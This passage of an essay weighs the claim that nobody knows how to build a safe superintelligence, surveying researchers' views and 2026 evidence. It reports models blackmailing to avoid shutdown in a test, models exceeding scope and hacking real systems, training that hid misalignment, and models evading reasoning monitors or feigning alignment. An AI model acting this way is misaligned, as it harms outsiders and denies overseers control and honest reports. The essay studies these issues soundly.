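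One remedy is to restart the clock when the method changes. Suppose that somebody reading Howlett's article on 12 August had judged that AI models capable of a serious attempt had existed for six months. Counting only those six months, the age rule gives a 35 per cent chance of a proof in the next 100 days. That is surely too high as a general policy, because most famous problems do not fall soon after a new tool appears, and the long record of failure shows that this one was hard. But even a small chance that the new clock was right would have mattered. If the reader gave it a one in ten chance, and otherwise kept to the old clock with its 0.16 per cent, her estimate for the 100 days would have been about 3.7 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the method had changed.

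The proof does not show that the forecasters were foolish. Events with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten, and anyone looking back from December will naturally pick the problem that was solved rather than P versus NP, which many people also wanted settled but which was still open. The 68 Erdős problems are a better guide because Bloom chose them before anyone knew which would be solved. But the remaining 51 may be solved more slowly if the first 17 were the easiest, or faster if the next models are much stronger.

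It therefore helps to estimate the hazard rate from how often comparable problems were solved in the last few months, and to recheck whenever somebody releases a stronger model or a new technique. OpenAI's collection of 6 October was a reason to recheck every neighbouring problem that week. In a field where a quarter of a chosen list of problems can be solved in a season, an old survey article is weak evidence that a problem is still open.

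Questions that need new observations have changed less, because a faster computer would not have shortened the six weeks the Albany patients spent taking fish oil before their first test. A claim that nobody has tested a treatment can reasonably go unchecked for months if no trial is already under way. If somebody could answer a question by thinking alone, a claim that nobody has answered it may need rechecking on the day it is used.

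## Testing the claim that nobody knows how to build a safe AI

In 2007 Nick was confident that nobody knew how to build a Friendly AI, while Yudkowsky thought it possible, though improbable, that somebody was quietly finishing one. People still make Nick's claim, now usually in the words "nobody knows how to build a safe AI". Like the uncle's remark about gravity, it needs tightening before anyone can test it. A chess program is an AI, and it is safe. The dispute is about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, and about alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue aims that people actually want. Even then, speakers use the sentence for four different claims:

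1. Nobody can show that any particular method would keep a superintelligence safe.
2. Nobody has a method that would in fact keep one safe.
3. Nobody will find such a method soon.
4. No such method is possible.

If no method is possible, the other three claims are also true. If nobody has a method that would work, nobody can show that an existing method would work, because nobody can show that a false claim is true. The reverse doesn't follow, because a method can work before anyone knows that it does.

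Computer science has a clear example. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a program that runs all possible programs in rotation, giving each a share of the time, and checks every answer that any of them proposes. If a fast method for solving 3SAT exists, it is one of the programs in the rotation, so Levin's program is fast too, apart from an enormous constant factor. If P equals NP, then, people have had a polynomial-time way of finding 3SAT solutions for more than fifty years and have been unable to show it. (Most experts think P≠NP, in which case Levin's program is slow.)

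If people had a method for solving 3SAT quickly but no good reason to rely on it, hardly anyone would say they knew how to solve 3SAT quickly. By the same standard, nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence if nobody can show that a method would work. Showing this means giving reasons that would satisfy a competent critic, which may fall well short of a proof. Saying that nobody knows how, in this sense, doesn't imply that current methods will fail.

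### Who makes which claim

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do think that present methods will fail, as the title of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) suggests, but their reason is not the lack of a safety proof. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the book's online supplement, they answer no and doubt that such a proof is possible even in principle. A proof covers a theoretical model of a machine, and the real machine may differ. For example, one can prove that no program can change a certain memory cell in an idealised computer, but on some real chips an attacker can change that cell by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side of it.

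They argue that companies grow an AI through training rather than designing its drives, and that these drives will relate "only tangentially" to what the operators intended. They expect this to go wrong by default. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where the state of the seatbelts hardly matters. But they don't claim that the problem is insoluble. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

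Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the state of the field, in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for research that led to modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger. Experts in a mature field don't disagree like this about how a machine works, so Yudkowsky and Soares compare the field to alchemy. This disagreement is good evidence that nobody can show that a method is safe, because a convincing demonstration would have led most experts to agree. It is weaker evidence that nobody has a method. Johann Friedrich Böttger, an alchemist, helped to make the first European hard porcelain in 1708 without any modern chemistry. But he could try again after a failed firing, having lost only some clay and fuel, whereas Yudkowsky fears that people will not get many attempts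 at a superintelligence.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes closest to claiming that no method is possible. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he points out that nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence, and argues that they can't control one fully. In one argument, he supposes that somebody orders a fully controlled AI to disobey. If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it is not under full control. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used Turing's work to argue that no program could check every possible AI and correctly report whether it will do harm.

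These arguments resemble barrier results, because they rule out some kinds of answer but not others. A safe AI doesn't have to follow contradictory orders, and its builder only has to be able to judge her own AI, which doesn't require a program that can judge every possible AI. She can also choose a design that is easier to judge, as engineers did with seL4, a small operating system whose code they proved matches its specification. Yampolskiy is right that nobody has established that control is possible, but this doesn't show that it is impossible.

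Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, makes the most detailed case for optimism. In January 2026 he published *Alignment is not solved*, with a subtitle adding that it increasingly looks solvable. His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI puts the model being tested into difficult situations, such as an imminent shutdown, and another AI judges its behaviour. Anthropic's models from late 2025 did much better in these audits than its models from six months earlier, and simple changes to training had large effects. Leike still calls the alignment of superintelligence "an unsolved problem", because people won't be able to understand much of what such a system does.

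Leike's plan is to avoid tackling that problem directly. People would first build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could still check its work, since it would be working in their field at roughly their level. Leike argues that if human researchers could eventually have found the answer, so could this AI. The argument assumes that human researchers could have found it, which Yampolskiy would reject. It also assumes that someone would notice the AI's mistakes. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that human researchers correct one another because they make different mistakes, while closely related AI models may all make the same ones.

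Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further than Leike. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he left his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He argues that models pick up human values from human writing, and that developers can learn from many failures because no single new model will be powerful enough to take over. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. He therefore gives good odds of avoiding extinction with existing methods, although his estimate may include futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence.

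Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted in 2025 from an internal company document, he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but argues that developers haven't yet met the parts of the problem he expects to be hard. One is judging work that is too complex for any person to follow. Another will arise if companies train AI on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. These tasks reward gathering money and influence, so they may produce an AI with its own goals that behaves well in training to protect them. Two years earlier he had put the chance of a catastrophe from this kind of training at 20–25 per cent, and he still considers it the most worrying danger. He lowered his estimate for another danger, that training an AI only to predict text would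 make it misaligned, from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent, because developers had since built much larger models and the problem hadn't appeared.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". So the head of research at one leading company, two senior alignment researchers at another, and the companies' harshest critics all accept that nobody can yet show that a method would keep a superintelligence safe. They disagree about whether existing methods would work anyway and how soon better ones will come.

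### Whether anyone would announce an answer

A company that could show it had a solution would have strong reasons to announce it. It could win over customers and regulators, and answer critics who want it to slow down. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a strategy he calls the "race to the top", in which the company shows how to build AI responsibly and this raises the standard for the whole industry. That strategy depends on announcing solutions, because competitors can't follow an example they haven't heard of.

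Developers also have reasons to keep a method private. Anthropic gave METR, a group that evaluates AI models, access to internal evidence for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. The assessment was about the pace of research, not alignment, but the same worry could apply to an alignment method. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment has mostly gone together with general progress in AI. For example, developers used human ratings of a model's answers to make it behave better, and this training also turned early language models into useful assistants. A rival could therefore use a real advance in alignment to build a better product.

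A company with this worry could announce that it had a method without revealing the details, perhaps after letting outside evaluators test it. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in December 2026, when they disclosed weaknesses in cryptography without naming the algorithms. GCHQ had no such reason to announce even that its discoveries existed. So an AI company's silence is better evidence that it has no solution than GCHQ's silence was that it had no new ciphers.

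People inside the companies have also said that they don't know how to build a safe AI, which is stronger evidence than silence. Pachocki's admission is awkward for OpenAI, since a competitor or a regulator could quote it. He can't see other companies' files, but Leike and Hubinger work at Anthropic. Their essays are about a year old, and a claim that nobody knows something needs a date. More recent evidence suggests that Anthropic doesn't think its position has improved. In August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for security specialists. A company that could prove its AI safe would surely gain more by asking for rules that only it could meet than by exaggerating the difficulty to encourage rules that would burden smaller rivals.

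Someone outside the companies might have thought of a method that would work and posted it on a blog. Few people can train the most capable models, so she probably couldn't test it. Like Swanson before the fish-oil trial, she would have a reasonable hypothesis but no result. Experts receive many proposals and would have no quick way to pick out hers. The method would be public, but nobody would know yet that it works.

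### What a method would need

A physicist can say that nobody has tested a theory because nobody has the machine the test requires. Making the same argument about safe AI depends on knowing what a safe AI requires. People disagree about that, but two requirements come up repeatedly. Developers need to predict how an AI will generalise from its training to new situations, and they need to be able to tell what it is doing when they can't follow its work.

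Pachocki writes that "we do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization", and thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Researchers at Anthropic have measured generalisation in particular cases. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail an engineer, in a fictional scenario, to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to remove such behaviour from one of Anthropic's older models, Claude Sonnet 4.

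They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists a temptation much like those in the test. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also gave good ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1 per cent. The researchers then achieved the same improvement with a different kind of material, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, and they needed only one twenty-eighth as much of it.

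The two approaches scored equally well on the test, but the model trained on giving advice also behaved best in a broader audit. Training on imitations of the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while removing little of it.

This weakens one of Leike's arguments. In January he wrote that this kind of misbehaviour had been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four months later, Kutasov and colleagues, including Leike, reported that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the test, and that it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike that training. The later models' scores are better evidence of progress because Anthropic didn't train them on such imitations.

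Other work from Anthropic shows how hard it is to infer an AI's values from its alignment training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, wrote in December (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where some training generalised well and some badly. Developers can sometimes get the generalisation they want, but they have to run the experiment to find out whether they have.

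Developers are also losing one of their ways of monitoring AI. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers or other models check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, partly because its models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down. Lindsey gives a similar account of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. His team is working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity. Hubinger expects these monitors to remain more reliable, because a more capable AI can pretend to be aligned more convincingly, but it is less clear that it can avoid thinking about the fact that it is pretending.

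All of this supports the claim that nobody can show a method would work. A developer who can't predict how training will generalise can't give a critic good reasons to trust the result. The same evidence is much weaker support for the claim that nobody has a method. Böttger made porcelain without a theory of chemistry, and nobody has established that building a safe AI requires a theory of generalisation. The missing accelerator is different, because physicists can calculate the energy their test would need.

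### What the companies' own models have done

If a company had a complete method for building safe AI and used it, one would expect its models to stay within their instructions. In 2026 some models did not. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

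Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into systems belonging to real companies or other outsiders. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. That search seemed complete to the people who ran it, but it had missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

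Pachocki describes a similar incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents followed a rule against tricking people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. He treats this as a failure to generalise.

These incidents are good evidence that neither company has a method that reliably keeps even its present models within bounds. They don't show that nobody has one, since a researcher elsewhere might have an idea the companies haven't tried. The incidents also came from tests in which developers had asked the models to hack and had removed the usual safeguards against it. In the four cases with the faulty set-up, the model may have had little reason to think anything was real. An optimist can add that engineers learn from failures like these.

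The absence of a disaster is equally poor evidence that somebody has a method. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low in the summer of 2026. The reviewers, who work at METR, attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report, not on an independent investigation of the models.

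Anthropic's own argument also depends partly on its models' limited abilities. The first claim in the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. In an earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) took some reassurance from weeks of public use without a major incident. These are sensible reasons to think that a particular model is safe to use now, but they wouldn't apply to a superintelligence, which would by definition have such abilities and which people couldn't safely try out for a few weeks.

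### No agreed check for a correct answer

The most important difference between safe AI and the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 is that a program could check the mathematical answers. When Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the Lean community certified it within a day, before anybody understood all of it. If a researcher released a correct method for building a safe superintelligence tomorrow, no program could certify it, and experts would probably still be arguing about it years later.

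Lean can check a proof because mathematicians have written down exactly what the theorem says, but nobody has written an agreed formal statement of what it means for an AI to be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even if somebody did, a proof would apply to the real world only as far as its assumptions about the world were correct. So in practice, people would have to test the AI's behaviour.

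Testing for rare failures takes many trials. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million failure-free trials. Stuart Russell has said that companies would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reduce the danger to the level society accepts from nuclear reactors. A company could perhaps run enough trials with the help of other AI systems. But the calculation assumes that the trials are like the situations that matter, and an AI that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could pass them all and still be unsafe.

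People must also be able to tell whether the AI passed each trial. Hubinger thinks this requirement makes it hard to oversee systems smarter than oneself. A person who can see from a transcript that something is wrong can correct it and try again, but if she can't understand the transcript, she has nothing to compare the AI's answer with. Leike compares this to improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Somebody who can't find a proof of 3SAT's difficulty can still check a proof that another person offers, but a reviewer may be unable to check a superintelligence's work.

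Researchers can partly check a proposed safety method by deliberately building a small misaligned model, called a model organism, and seeing whether the method detects or repairs the fault. They know the right answer because they created the fault. This resembles testing a literature search on old problems with known solutions, and it has the same weakness. The test includes only faults that somebody knew how to create, and a superintelligence might have others. Anthropic describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging", even though it has several benchmarks for common failures.

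Garriga-Alonso's argument suggests that people don't need to recognise a correct method in advance if they can fail many times and survive. They can keep the methods that haven't failed, as builders of bridges and aeroplanes have done. This works as long as people notice the failures and can recover from them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first failure of a superintelligence to be irreversible, and Hubinger expects increasingly capable models to hide their failures better. The dispute depends more on whether either of these predictions is right than on whether anyone can produce a proof.

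Without an agreed check, people can also make the opposite mistake of believing they have an answer when they don't. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* warns about projects that have funding, users and citations but do nothing to make the world safer, and whose members never find out. The same could happen with an alignment method that became popular because it improved test scores. Mathematicians sometimes accept a faulty proof too, but another mathematician, or now the proof checker Lean, can find the faulty step.

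### Putting numbers on the silence

The formula for how strongly not having heard an answer counts as evidence that nobody has one can show where optimists and pessimists disagree. The inputs below are examples of what a pessimist and an optimist might each accept, and nobody named here has proposed them.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance beforehand that somebody has a method that would work | 1% | 50% |
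| Chance that its owner could show that it works | 60% | 25% |
| Chance that you would hear, if the owner could show it | 80% | 80% |
| *h*, the chance that you would hear of a working method | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Chance that somebody has a working method, after hearing nothing | 0.5% | 44% |
| Chance that somebody can show that a method works, after hearing nothing | 0.1% | 3% |

The value of *h* is the product of the two rows above it. The optimist's *h* is lower because she thinks the method that works may be the ordinary one companies already use. Although that method is widely known, nobody has heard that it will work on a superintelligence. The pessimist expects a real solution to be a new theory, which experts would be more likely to recognise.

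The difference comes almost entirely from the starting estimate. If the optimist adopts the pessimist's *h*, her 44 per cent falls only to 34 per cent. If she keeps her own *h* and adopts the pessimist's starting estimate, it falls to 0.8 per cent. But the two nearly agree on the last row, because both think they would probably have heard from anyone who could show that a method works.

Hubinger's essay helps explain why experience hasn't brought their estimates together. Suppose today's models were 90 per cent likely to behave fairly well if alignment is easy, and 70 per cent likely if it is hard, because the hard parts come later. Someone who began by giving "easy" a 50 per cent chance should then raise it only to 56 per cent. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes the same evidence in a way both could accept: models have become more aligned as they have become more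 capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

### Whether a method may come soon

None of these figures shows that a method is far off. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, so the problem is about 25 years old. The rule based on a problem's age gives a one in 26 chance that it will be solved within the next year. But that rule did badly in 2026 on problems that AI had suddenly become able to work on, and AI has begun to work on alignment too. Anthropic has had Claude train other models, without human help, to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery.

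An AI can try thousands of mathematical proofs because the proof checker Lean rejects the wrong ones. Similarly, it can quickly improve whatever alignment researchers know how to measure, and Leike lists several areas where they can measure progress. But he also reports little progress in 2025 on training AI for tasks whose results are hard to judge. If the hard part of alignment is such a task, faster research may produce many more candidate methods without showing which to trust.

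How soon someone finds a method also depends on how much effort people make. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. So anyone who predicts that nobody will find a method soon is also predicting how hard companies and governments will look for one.
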